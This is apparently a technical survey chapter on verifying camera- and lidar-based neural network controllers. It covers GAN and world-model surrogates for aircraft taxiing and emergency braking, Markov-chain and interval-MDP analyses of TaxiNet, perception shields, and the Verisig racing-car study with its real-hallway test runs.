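In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained the network to estimate the aircraft's position and heading from labelled runway images, using supervised learning without reinforcement learning. The system is still the standard test of cameras in the loop because, as with a reinforcement learning policy that reads images, each action moves the aircraft and so changes the next image. A verifier needs only the finished network, regardless of how it was trained. This network is also unusually small, with 32 ReLUs.

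The images are small too, at 8 by 16 pixels. Julian and colleagues start with 200 by 360 colour pixels, crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the rest to grey, and divide it into 128 squares. For each square they keep the average of the 16 brightest pixels, which preserves the thin white runway markings. They then brighten or darken the image until its average is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 400 simulated runs from random starting points, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds.

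### Joining a generator to the network

Even 128 pixels are far too many for a grid. With only two brightness levels per pixel there would be 2¹²⁸ images, and almost none of them would look like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way to avoid describing the set of images directly. (This is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

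The image generator was trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks compete. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two latent variables, random numbers that account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a centre-line dash is in view. The training set was 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of the runway.

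Katz and colleagues then fed the generator's output directly into the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and an ordinary verifier can bound its output. This network has since become a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 60 queries based on it, each about a single evaluation of the network.

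The first generator was too complex for the verifier, so the team trained a smaller network to imitate it. The generator also tended to produce flawed images when a latent variable was near either end of its range, so the proof covers values from −0.8 to 0.8 instead of the full range from −1 to 1.

The proof divides the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the lowest and highest steering angle over all the states in the cell and all the permitted latent values. The motion follows

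p′ = p + vΔt sin θ and θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, L is the distance between the front and back wheels, and Δt is the time step. Larger values of p, θ and φ can only make the next values larger, so the extremes of each cell give bounds on the next state. Every cell that overlaps these bounds counts as reachable.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. They also computed where the aircraft can go from any position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. This reachable set shrinks to a small region around the centre line and stops changing after 16 seconds. Because the set is then invariant, this guarantee has no time limit.

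The second result doesn't imply that the aircraft stays on the runway in the meantime. By the equations above, an aircraft that starts 9.9 metres out and points 10 degrees outwards will cross the edge by about a quarter of a metre before it turns back, even if the network's estimates are perfect.

### Composing and unrolling steps

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, identified two reasons why the final region was larger than necessary. The original method treats any steering angle in a cell's range as possible anywhere in that cell, which loses the link between state and action. It also rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step.

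To keep the link between state and action, they composed the generator, network and dynamics into one function and analysed that. Their first attempt, with the verifier α,β-CROWN, failed because its initial bounds on the steering angle were so loose that the angle's tangent could be infinite. They then used the verifier nnenum, which computes the network's possible outputs exactly and records how they depend on the inputs. To reduce the rounding, they unrolled the loop by joining two copies of the cycle and rounding only after the second.

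| Method | Cells reachable in two steps from one cell | Cells in the final region | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | Not reported |
| Composed, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composed, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

In these runs the regions settled after 22 to 26 seconds, although Katz and colleagues had reported 16 seconds for the same starting set.

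The extra precision matters when the proof has little margin. With cells twice as wide in each direction, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a network trained less, the original method failed and both composed versions succeeded. But unrolling a second step took 77 times as long, and each further step adds another copy of the networks and two more latent variables.

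### Emergency braking

The second test case does involve reinforcement learning. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Cai and Koutsoukos built an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. As a car approaches a stopped vehicle, a perception network uses a camera image to estimate the distance between them. A second network turns this estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command. It learned this over 1,000 training episodes, with a reward for stopping between 1 and 3 metres short of the vehicle.

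Cai and colleagues replaced the camera with a GAN that produces 32 by 32 pixel images from the distance and four latent variables. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells and asked from which cells the car always stops in time. Simulations starting from 3,463 of these cells produced crashes.

Analysing one step at a time could not prove any cell safe, even with the car 60 metres away and almost stationary. The controller acts 20 times a second, so a car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels at most 1.5 centimetres per step. A cell is 60 centimetres long, but if the car can get even a centimetre into the next cell, the analysis includes every position in that cell. The modelled car can therefore advance a full cell at each step and hit the obstacle after a hundred steps. Analysing three steps at a time proved 2,669 cells safe and left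 3,868 undecided.

Slowing the controller to 5 commands a second helped more, cutting the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%. The car moves further between roundings, so the rounding error is smaller relative to its movement. The slower controller braked slightly worse, and simulations found crashes from 4.4% more cells, but a designer who judged controllers by how much of the grid they could verify would still choose it.

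### World models with physical latent variables

The latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting a range of them represents. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses measurable quantities instead. For the colour version of the braking system, the single latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a guarantee over that range at least refers to a physical condition.

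Their world model, a network that predicts what a camera would record, needs no discriminator. They recorded images from simulated drives, with the state and sun altitude for each, then trained the model to reproduce the images, which takes about 30 seconds. The state determines the layout of the scene, and the latent variables only rescale and shift the brightness of each channel. The model uses operations that standard verifiers can bound.

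Akinwande and colleagues compared the models with the earlier generators on images that they had kept out of training:

| System | Surrogate | Parameters | Typical pixel error (0 to 1 scale) | Structural similarity (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN of Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
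| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The comparison is slightly uneven. The colour world model received the true sun altitude for each image, while the GANs had to use the midpoint of their latent ranges. But the taxiing GAN had an advantage because its training data included the test images.

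For taxiing, the study evaluates only image quality, because earlier work had already verified the system. For braking, it also adds a new verification procedure. The program first simulates thousands of runs from each cell to look for a crash. If it finds none, it computes bounds on the states the car can reach from that cell, splitting the cell where the bounds are too loose. For cells that are still unresolved, it works backwards from a crash and tries to show that no state within those bounds can lead to one.

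| Surrogate | Procedure | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The complete result in the second row is for the old GAN, so it shows the strength of the procedure but is not evidence about world models. More than half of the proofs came from the backward analysis. The third row is unfinished. After 550 hours on a graphics processor, the program had not yet reached 1,822 of the undecided cells.

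No controller could prevent most of the crashes. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs nearly 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In almost a third of the grid, the car is too close and too fast to stop in time.

The colour result also uses a simpler perception network than the original system's, which relies on attention and is hard to bound. In ten hours of compute, the procedure verified 120 cells with the simple network and ten with an attention network of the original size. The larger attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 17 centimetres in its distance estimates, against 38 for the simple one.

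### Which images the guarantee covers

Let G(s) be the set of images that the generator can produce in state s, and O(s) the set that a real camera could take there. If G(s) contained O(s) for every state, the generator would over-approximate the camera, and a "safe" verdict would also hold for the real camera. A weaker condition would be enough: in every state, the images in G(s) lead to every action that the images in O(s) can lead to. Nobody has proved either condition for any of these generators, so each is a surrogate that may omit real images and include impossible ones.

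Restricting the range of the latent variables shrinks G(s) further. For taxiing, the range from −0.8 to 0.8 keeps 64% of the combinations used in training. For the grey braking system, Cai and colleagues list the four latent variables as draws from a standard normal distribution, but their proof confines each to between −0.01 and 0.01. Only about four in a billion random draws would fall inside that box. The proof therefore covers little more than one image for each distance, and the same limit applies to the complete result for the grey GAN.

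Experiments on a similar system suggest which omissions matter. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system developed by Boeing, in about 4,000 simulated runs with varied weather, times of day and starting points. The aircraft got within 1.5 metres of the centre line in ten seconds and stayed there in only 55% of runs, and it left the runway in 9%. It did badly in the early morning and at runway intersections, and it was erratic on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues suspected that the erratic behaviour was caused by the aircraft's shadow, which moves across the image after noon, and the behaviour disappeared when they switched shadows off in the simulator.

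When they gave the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, every case that had failed now passed. The fault was entirely in perception, which a generator has to represent. A generator trained on images without low sun, shadows or crossings cannot be expected to produce them, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

### Lighting that changes at every step

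In all these proofs, the latent variables may take any permitted value at every step, although real lighting hardly changes during a run. Akinwande and colleagues kept the sun's altitude fixed throughout each recorded drive, but in their proof it can jump from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second.

If a shadow makes the taxiing network estimate the aircraft's position as a metre too far left in every image, the controller will steer the aircraft to about a metre right of the centre line. If the error changes sign at random from image to image, most of it cancels out.

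A worst-case proof covers both cases, but the analysis may also find crashes that could not happen under a real sun. Replaying a crash with the sun fixed would show whether it depends on the sun jumping between images. The sun's altitude could be added to the state, like the condition of the worn motor, but the grid would then need a third dimension. A probabilistic analysis that drew new lighting for every image could underestimate the risk, because it would average out errors that really last all afternoon.

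### How closely the generators match the camera

Katz and colleagues looked directly for missing images by using a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce. The test showed that one version of the generator, which they rejected, produced only images from between the dashes. For the version they used, the worst match differed from its training image by a slight shift in the angle of an edge line. The network's estimates had similar errors on generated and simulated images, and nine simulated runs looked much the same with either. But the test used the generator's training images, which all came from a simulator.

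Images can be closer to the real ones than the generator's usually are and still lead to a different outcome. In an earlier stress test, Julian and colleagues searched for small pixel changes that would steer the aircraft off the taxiway. They found none when each pixel could change by up to 0.027, but at 0.028 they found a sequence of 26 altered images that did. The typical error of the taxiing GAN in the table above is larger, at 0.041, although its errors are not chosen to steer the aircraft off the taxiway and the stress test used a different steering formula.

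Another weakness of the pixel errors reported by Akinwande and colleagues as evidence of coverage is that they compare each real image with only one generated image. A model that produced only the average image for each state could therefore score well while leaving out all the variation among images of that state.

Safety depends on whether the controller acts the same way on both images. Geng, Li and colleagues trained their model partly on this criterion in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025). They tested it on four controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including one for braking. In MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, adding the criterion made the images slightly less accurate but cut the error in the controller's actions from 0.248 to 0.018. The car's path in the model then differed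 from its path with the simulator's camera by 0.07% of the range of each state variable, down from 3.05%.

Their model has no latent variables, so it produces one image per state. The bounds on how well each system met its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Part of this narrowing comes from leaving out variation that a real camera would record, which Akinwande and colleagues criticise. On the braking task, the two paths still differed by 4.45%. Geng and colleagues leave a statistical bound on such differences to future work.

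## Aircraft taxiing by camera: perception replaced by error rates

The taxiing controller steers using only the network's estimates of position and heading, so a proof can leave out the images and model how often those estimates are wrong.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, the Boeing system that Fremont and colleagues had tested in simulation. TaxiNet's network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, so it is far larger than the one Katz and colleagues joined to an image generator. Its size doesn't matter, because the method needs only the network's outputs on a set of labelled images.

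### From counts to a Markov chain

The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it. The team divided the permitted positions into five classes (the centre and two on each side) and the headings into three. They then ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and counted how often it assigned each true class to each possible class. Developers routinely make such a table, called a confusion matrix, to evaluate a classifier. These are the counts for heading:

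| True heading | Network's answer: straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The first row covers 4,748 + 2,139 + 148 = 7,035 images. Dividing each count by this total gives the network's output probabilities when the aircraft is pointing straight ahead: 0.675 for "straight", 0.304 for "left" and 0.021 for "right".

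These probabilities go into a Markov chain, which is an MDP with no choices. At each step, the chain draws an estimated heading from the row for the true heading, and an estimated position in the same way from a second table. The controller turns the two estimates into a command to go straight, left or right, and the dynamics give the next true position and heading. For example, when the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network gets both estimates right with probability 0.842 × 0.675, or about 57%, and the controller makes an unnecessary turn 39% of the time.

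A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the paths to failure, which took less than a tenth of a second for the longest runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the results without printing the numbers, but anyone can calculate them from the code they published for the chain. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, has a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves and a 1.7% chance of turning too far. Within 29 moves, these chances rise to about 21% and 26%, so nearly half of all runs fail. These figures don't predict how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway, because the model of steering is so coarse that a single wrong turn moves the aircraft into the next position class.

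The team also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules that use the network's internal values to reject images it is likely to misjudge. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and on those the network's accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. This lowered both failure probabilities.

### Errors with a lasting cause

The chain draws new estimates at every step using only the true state, so it assumes that, given the true state, an error at one step doesn't change the probability of an error at the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their images must be independent samples from a fixed distribution, which must stay the same in operation. But low sun or a dirty lens affects one image after another, so errors within a run could be closely linked even if both conditions held over a whole year of taxiing.

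Suppose the network is wrong 10% of the time, and the aircraft fails after three errors in a row. If errors are independent, the probability that the network is wrong at any three given consecutive steps is 0.1³ = 0.001. If the errors instead have a cause that lasts for the whole run, so that the network is always wrong in 10% of runs and never wrong in the others, that probability is 0.1, which is 100 times as high, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

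Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high. Over 1,000 steps, independent errors produce three in a row in about 59% of runs. With the lasting cause, only 10% of runs fail, however long they are.

The analysis of the guard depends on the same assumption. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. In the model, each new image has a 17.9% chance of rejection regardless of earlier rejections, so the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, about one in 30 million. But if the guard rejected the first image because of glare, it would probably reject the next nine as well.

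The network's accuracy depends on lasting conditions such as lighting. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimates heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half of all runs are bright and half are dark, a single table for both conditions gives an error rate of 27.4% and a 2.1% probability of three wrong headings in a row. Separate tables give probabilities of 0.07% for bright runs and 9.8% for dark ones, an average of 4.9%.

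Watson and colleagues therefore make one table for each condition. They divide a run into scenarios, each with one condition and a fixed number of steps. For each scenario, they calculate the probability of failure from each starting state and the probabilities of the states in which the aircraft may end up. They can then combine these results to find the probability of failure over a sequence of scenarios. For example, an aircraft might have a 1% chance of failing in a bright stretch and a 10% chance of failing in the dark stretch that follows if it survives the first. Its total chance of failing is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.9%. The method can also bound the risk when the order of the conditions is unknown.

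This deals only with the causes somebody has thought to separate. Within a scenario, the chain still treats errors as independent, so it would not account for a shadow that causes network errors throughout one bright run.

Testing whether errors are linked requires labelled images from many separate runs, kept in the order the camera recorded them, because shuffled images don't show which errors followed one another. After an error, the network in the example is wrong again 10% of the time if errors are independent, the same rate as at any other step, and every time if the error has a lasting cause. The number of runs matters more than the number of images, since 10,000 images from one afternoon cover only that afternoon's lighting.

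### Confidence intervals on the error rates

Even if errors are independent, the frequencies in the table are only estimates. The network mistook 2,139 straight headings for left, and the 95% confidence interval for this error rate is about 29.3% to 31.5%. The class furthest to the left had only 398 images. The network recognised 101 of them, and the interval for this recognition rate is wider, at about 21% to 30%. The data are scarcest near the edges of the taxiway, where an error is most dangerous.

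Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to combine the uncertainty in all the counts into one interval for the probability of failure. The calculation was so slow that they could not get beyond three moves within two hours. To get even that far, they had to leave out every kind of error that had not occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. In the one case they could calculate both with and without these errors, over two moves, the results differed little.

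The intervals are narrow because they are calculated as if every image were independent. If the 7,035 images of straight headings came from a few dozen drives, and predictions for images from the same drive tend to be right or wrong together, the true uncertainty would be much larger.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that error rates can also vary within a class, an uncertainty that intervals on the counts don't cover. TaxiNet's five position classes together cover 16 metres of taxiway, and the network may be more accurate at one end of a class than at the other. The average error rate for the class is then right only if the aircraft's positions in operation are distributed across the class in the same way as those in the test images.

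Cleaveland and colleagues estimated how the rate changes within each class and widened the intervals to allow for it. They proved that the resulting interval MDP is conservative with high probability, meaning that the safety it guarantees is no higher than the true safety. They tested the method on emergency braking, using a synthetic detector and the object detector YOLO11 in CARLA. The widened models were conservative in these tests, while simpler ones were not.

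### Does the model fit a new environment?

Confidence intervals allow for a limited sample from one environment, but engineers may want to use the system at another airport or in another season. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, published in August 2025 a method that builds a model in one environment and then measures how well it fits another. It has three steps:

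1. **Abstraction.** Divide the state space into tiles, collect perception estimates in each one, and put Clopper-Pearson intervals around the error rates. Together with the controller and dynamics, these intervals form an interval MDP.
2. **Verification.** Compute the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.
3. **Validation.** Collect new data in the new environment. For each tile, start by treating all possible error rates as equally likely, update this with the new data, and draw many sets of rates that are now plausible. The tile's score is the share of these draws that lie inside the original intervals.

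The first experiment was a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of where the waypoint is. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates in each, the guaranteed probability of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from the nearest of the ten starting points tested. Peper and colleagues then calculated fit scores for four new data sets from the original environment and ten from environments in which the estimates had a constant error:

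| Environment | Actual success rate | Median fit score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3 units (ten data sets) | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0 |

The score separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy. The team left out shifts smaller than 2.45 units because they could not tell whether the model still applied to them. Engineers would need the score most in those cases.

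The second experiment used the MountainCar task with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A vision network estimated the car's position from noisy images, while the policy received the exact speed. For one starting state, the method guaranteed that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps with a probability of at least 99.91%. But in that state the car is just short of the goal and moving at top speed, so it needs only a few steps to get there.

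Peper and colleagues describe the result as a nested guarantee: with a certain confidence that the model fits the new environment, the system succeeds with at least a certain probability. In their theorem, this confidence is the probability that all the new error rates lie inside the model's intervals, but the experiments report the median of the scores for individual tiles. The median can be 0.7 even if nearly half the tiles don't fit at all. The team chose it to keep the very low scores of tiles with little data from dominating the result. Even the lowest tile score would be too optimistic, since two tiles that each fit with a probability of 0.7, judged from separate data, both fit with a probability of only 0.49. The scores are useful for detecting a changed environment, but they are not the confidence that the theorem requires.

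The model also samples the environment's random effects independently at every step. An environment with the same error rates could therefore get a good score even if its errors come in long runs.

### Shields for agents that misjudge their state

Another way to deal with perception errors is to restrict what the controller may do while it is running. The shields described earlier require the agent's true state, which a taxiing aircraft has to estimate.

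In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) make the perception network return a set of possible states instead of a single one. Conformal prediction uses labelled images to adjust the size of the sets so that a set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for new images from the same source. The shield then permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If no action qualifies, the agent is stuck and has to stop or hand over control.

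They tested the shield on a simulated taxiway with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. Raising the chosen probability from 95% to 99.5% made failures rarer, but the sets grew and the robot got stuck more often.

Scarbro and colleagues proved a bound on the risk of a whole run only for agents that always know their true state. If the shield limits the risk of each action to 10%, the strictest limit they tested, the chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 96% for 30 steps. They left a guarantee for agents with perception errors to future work. Such a guarantee is hard to prove because the shield changes which states the agent visits, so the images it sees in operation no longer come from the same distribution as those used to adjust the sets.

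### A bound that shrinks with every step

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, proved a guarantee for agents with perception errors. (A POMDP is an MDP with partial observability.) Their shield uses the whole history of estimates and actions to maintain a belief, a probability for each possible true state, which it updates after every new estimate. Because the error rates are known only as intervals, the shield tracks a set that contains every belief the intervals allow.

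The shield permits an action only if, under every belief in the set, the action is acceptable in the true state with probability at least β. An acceptable action keeps the agent in the safe region for the next step with probability at least γ. The agent therefore stays safe through each step with probability at least βγ, and through H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. Failures at different steps don't need to be independent, because the βγ bound holds at each step whatever has happened before.

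If βγ is 0.99, the bound is about 82% over 20 steps (0.99²⁰) and about 37% over 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰). To guarantee 99% over 100 steps, βγ would have to be about 0.9999.

The bound holds only if the true error rates lie inside the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal can achieve this with any chosen confidence by using wide enough Clopper-Pearson intervals. But that confidence refers to the random choice of test images, and it carries over to operation only if the error rates are the same as in the data. The proof also assumes that the dynamics are known exactly.

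The protection that β provides also depends on errors being independent. Suppose the aircraft is equally likely to be left or right of the centre line, and the network identifies the correct side 90% of the time. After three consecutive outputs of "left", with the aircraft still on the same side, the belief that it is on the left rises to 99.9%. But if a shadow produces the same output in every image, the second and third outputs add no information, and the correct probability is still 90%. A shield with β = 0.95 would then permit an action that is wrong one time in ten. The shield allows error rates to vary from step to step, but only within the intervals. After one error with a lasting cause, the chance of another is close to 100%, far outside any interval around 10%.

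Scarbro and Mangal compared the bound with simulated runs of a controller trained by reinforcement learning. One task was taxiing, with error rates from TaxiNet data, and another was crossing a grid with obstacles. In one set of runs they drew the error rates at random from the intervals, and in the other they searched the intervals for rates that caused as many failures as possible. In both tasks γ is 1, so the bound is simply β^H:

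| Task | β | Steps | Guaranteed to avoid failure | Avoided failure, random rates | Avoided failure, worst rates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 0.85 | 20 | 3.9% | 56.5% | 65.0% |
| Taxiing | 0.90 | 20 | 12.2% | 74.5% | 66.5% |
| Taxiing | 0.95 | 20 | 35.8% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| Obstacles | 0.95 | 25 | 27.7% | 94% | 92% |

The bound held in every case but was far below the observed rates. The observed rates overstate the shield's usefulness because they count stuck runs as successes. In the taxiing task with β = 0.95, only about 39% of runs reached the end without failing or getting stuck.

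In a separate comparison on simulated taxiing data, the earlier conformal shield at its safest setting failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The new shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The new shield also needs far more computation, because it solves many optimisation problems after every estimate. It was practical for taxiing (16 states) and the obstacle grid (50 states), but not for the other two tasks, which had 82 and 344 states.

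## A verified racing car on a real track

The taxiing studies compared their models with simulators or recorded images, never with a moving aircraft. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained twelve neural networks by reinforcement learning to steer a small racing car, tried to prove each one safe, and then ran all twelve on the car in a real hallway. This was an early test of how well closed-loop proofs hold for a physical machine.

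### The car and its model

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car that can reach 40 miles per hour. The team fixed the throttle, which limited the car to about 2.4 metres per second, so the network controlled only the steering. Ten times a second, the network reads distances from a lidar and outputs a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees.

The car's motion follows a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel:

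ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = (v/L) tan δ

Here (x, y) is the position, v the speed, θ the heading, δ the steering angle, and L = 0.45 metres the distance between the axles. At top speed and full steering, the car turns about 82 degrees per second, so a right-angled corner takes just over a second, or about eleven decisions. The model leaves out sideways slip, which is small at this speed.

The lidar model uses the known positions of the walls. If the nearest point of a wall is d metres away, a ray at an angle φ to the shortest line to that wall gives a reading of d/cos φ metres. Near a corner, a ray can hit any of four walls, and the model determines which one by comparing the ray's direction with the directions of the two corners.

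These simple equations make verification hard. Suppose the car is 0.75 metres from a side wall. A ray at 80 degrees measures 4.32 metres and a ray at 81 degrees measures 4.79, so a one-degree difference in the heading changes the reading by almost half a metre. If the heading is uncertain, a ray can also hit either of two walls, and the verifier then has to follow both possibilities.

The car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds, long enough to take a right turn and get about halfway along the next stretch. The property to verify is that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall. A proof covers every start in the range and all 70 decisions, without using probabilities.

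### Turning a network into a differential equation

Engineers already had tools for hybrid systems, in which variables follow differential equations within a mode and can jump when the mode changes. The car and its lidar fit this description, but a neural network does not. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem for networks built from smooth functions such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

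The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ). If g(t) = σ(tx) for a fixed input x, then

dg/dt = x g (1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(x).

Running this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore computes the neuron's output. For an input of 2, g starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.88. The variable t is artificial, and the car does not move while the equation runs.

Each layer of the network becomes one mode, in which all its neurons evolve together. The racing controllers use the tanh function, whose equation is dg/dt = x(1 − g²), starting from g = 0. At t = 1 the system jumps to the next mode and calculates the next layer's inputs. After the last layer, the steering angle enters the car's equations, which run for a tenth of a second before the next lidar reading.

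This translation is exact, so it adds no spurious behaviour. The approximation comes from Flow\*, an existing tool that encloses the reachable sets of the combined system in Taylor models. The method does not apply to ReLU networks, whose slope changes abruptly.

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues first used Verisig on MountainCar, to try to prove that a controller always earns a reward of at least 90. Verisig proved this for starting positions from −0.59 to −0.4 but not for those from −0.6 to −0.59. The claim is false for that second range, since a run from −0.6 earned only 88.

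### What Verisig could prove about the car

Lidar made the racing car much harder to verify. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the twelve controllers read only 21 of them. The team cut the range of starting positions into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and tried to verify each separately, using pieces of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres if the proof failed. Verisig succeeded for ten controllers. The team stopped the other two attempts after ten hours on the smallest pieces, so those results are inconclusive.

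Each piece took 1.1 to 6.4 hours on average, depending on the controller. Among the controllers that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces, the slowest took over 460 hours of computing for its 100 pieces. As in the CLIPPER tests, the network was the easier part, taking at most a fifth of the time. The car and lidar equations took the rest.

Verisig could handle up to about 40 rays. For one controller with 41 rays, it verified 98 of the 100 pieces of the starting range. The team stopped the runs on the other two after 24 hours, leaving 4 millimetres of the range unproved. Attempts to verify controllers with 61 rays, or with 41 rays and a larger network, failed.

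The 7-second horizon was easier to extend. In 2021, Ivanov and others divided the track into segments and joined separate proofs using conditions at the start and end of each segment. They verified a controller in simulation for any sequence made up of five kinds of segment.

### Ten runs for each controller

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but some of its surfaces were reflective. The team drove each controller ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unmodified. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than staying 0.3 metres away. The team trained the controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor, TD3.

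| Training | Neurons per layer | Verification | Safe runs of 10, covered | Safe runs of 10, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | Proved, 0.2 cm pieces | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG | 64 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG | 64 | Inconclusive | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | Proved, 0.2 cm pieces | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | Proved, 0.2 cm pieces | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG | 128 | Inconclusive | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 | 64 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 8 | 9 |
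| TD3 | 64 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 64 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 | 128 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 9 | 9 |

These figures come from the published paper. The preprint, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, reported proofs for only seven controllers, so the totals depend on the version:

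| Version | Surfaces | Safe runs, verified controllers | Safe runs, other controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 2020 | Covered | 90 of 100 | 19 of 20 |
| Published, 2020 | Uncovered | 64 of 100 | 8 of 20 |
| Preprint, 2019 | Covered | 64 of 70 | 45 of 50 |
| Preprint, 2019 | Uncovered | 47 of 70 | 29 of 50 |

The two versions also differ on one driving result. The TD3 controller with five safe uncovered runs in the published version has nine in the preprint. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which reused the recordings, also reports nine. That count would raise the published total for verified controllers from 64 to 68. The 2023 paper describes all twelve controllers as verified, which neither version of the original study supports.

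### What the runs can support

Controllers trained in the model usually drove safely in a hallway that resembled it, whether or not Verisig could finish the proof. When the surfaces were covered, the verified controllers were safe in 90% of runs and the other two in 95%. Even if every run were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 82% to 95% and 75% to 99.9%, too wide to establish which group was safer. Ivanov and colleagues write that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance in the covered runs, but these results don't support that claim if it means that verified controllers drove more safely than the others.

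The uncovered runs look more favourable to verification, with 64% safe against 40%. But the ten runs of one controller are hardly independent, since they share a network and a hallway, and the 40% comes from only two controllers, one with eight safe runs and one with none. Of the 66 ways to pick two of the twelve controllers, 13 give eight safe runs or fewer in total, so two controllers picked at random would do this badly about one time in five.

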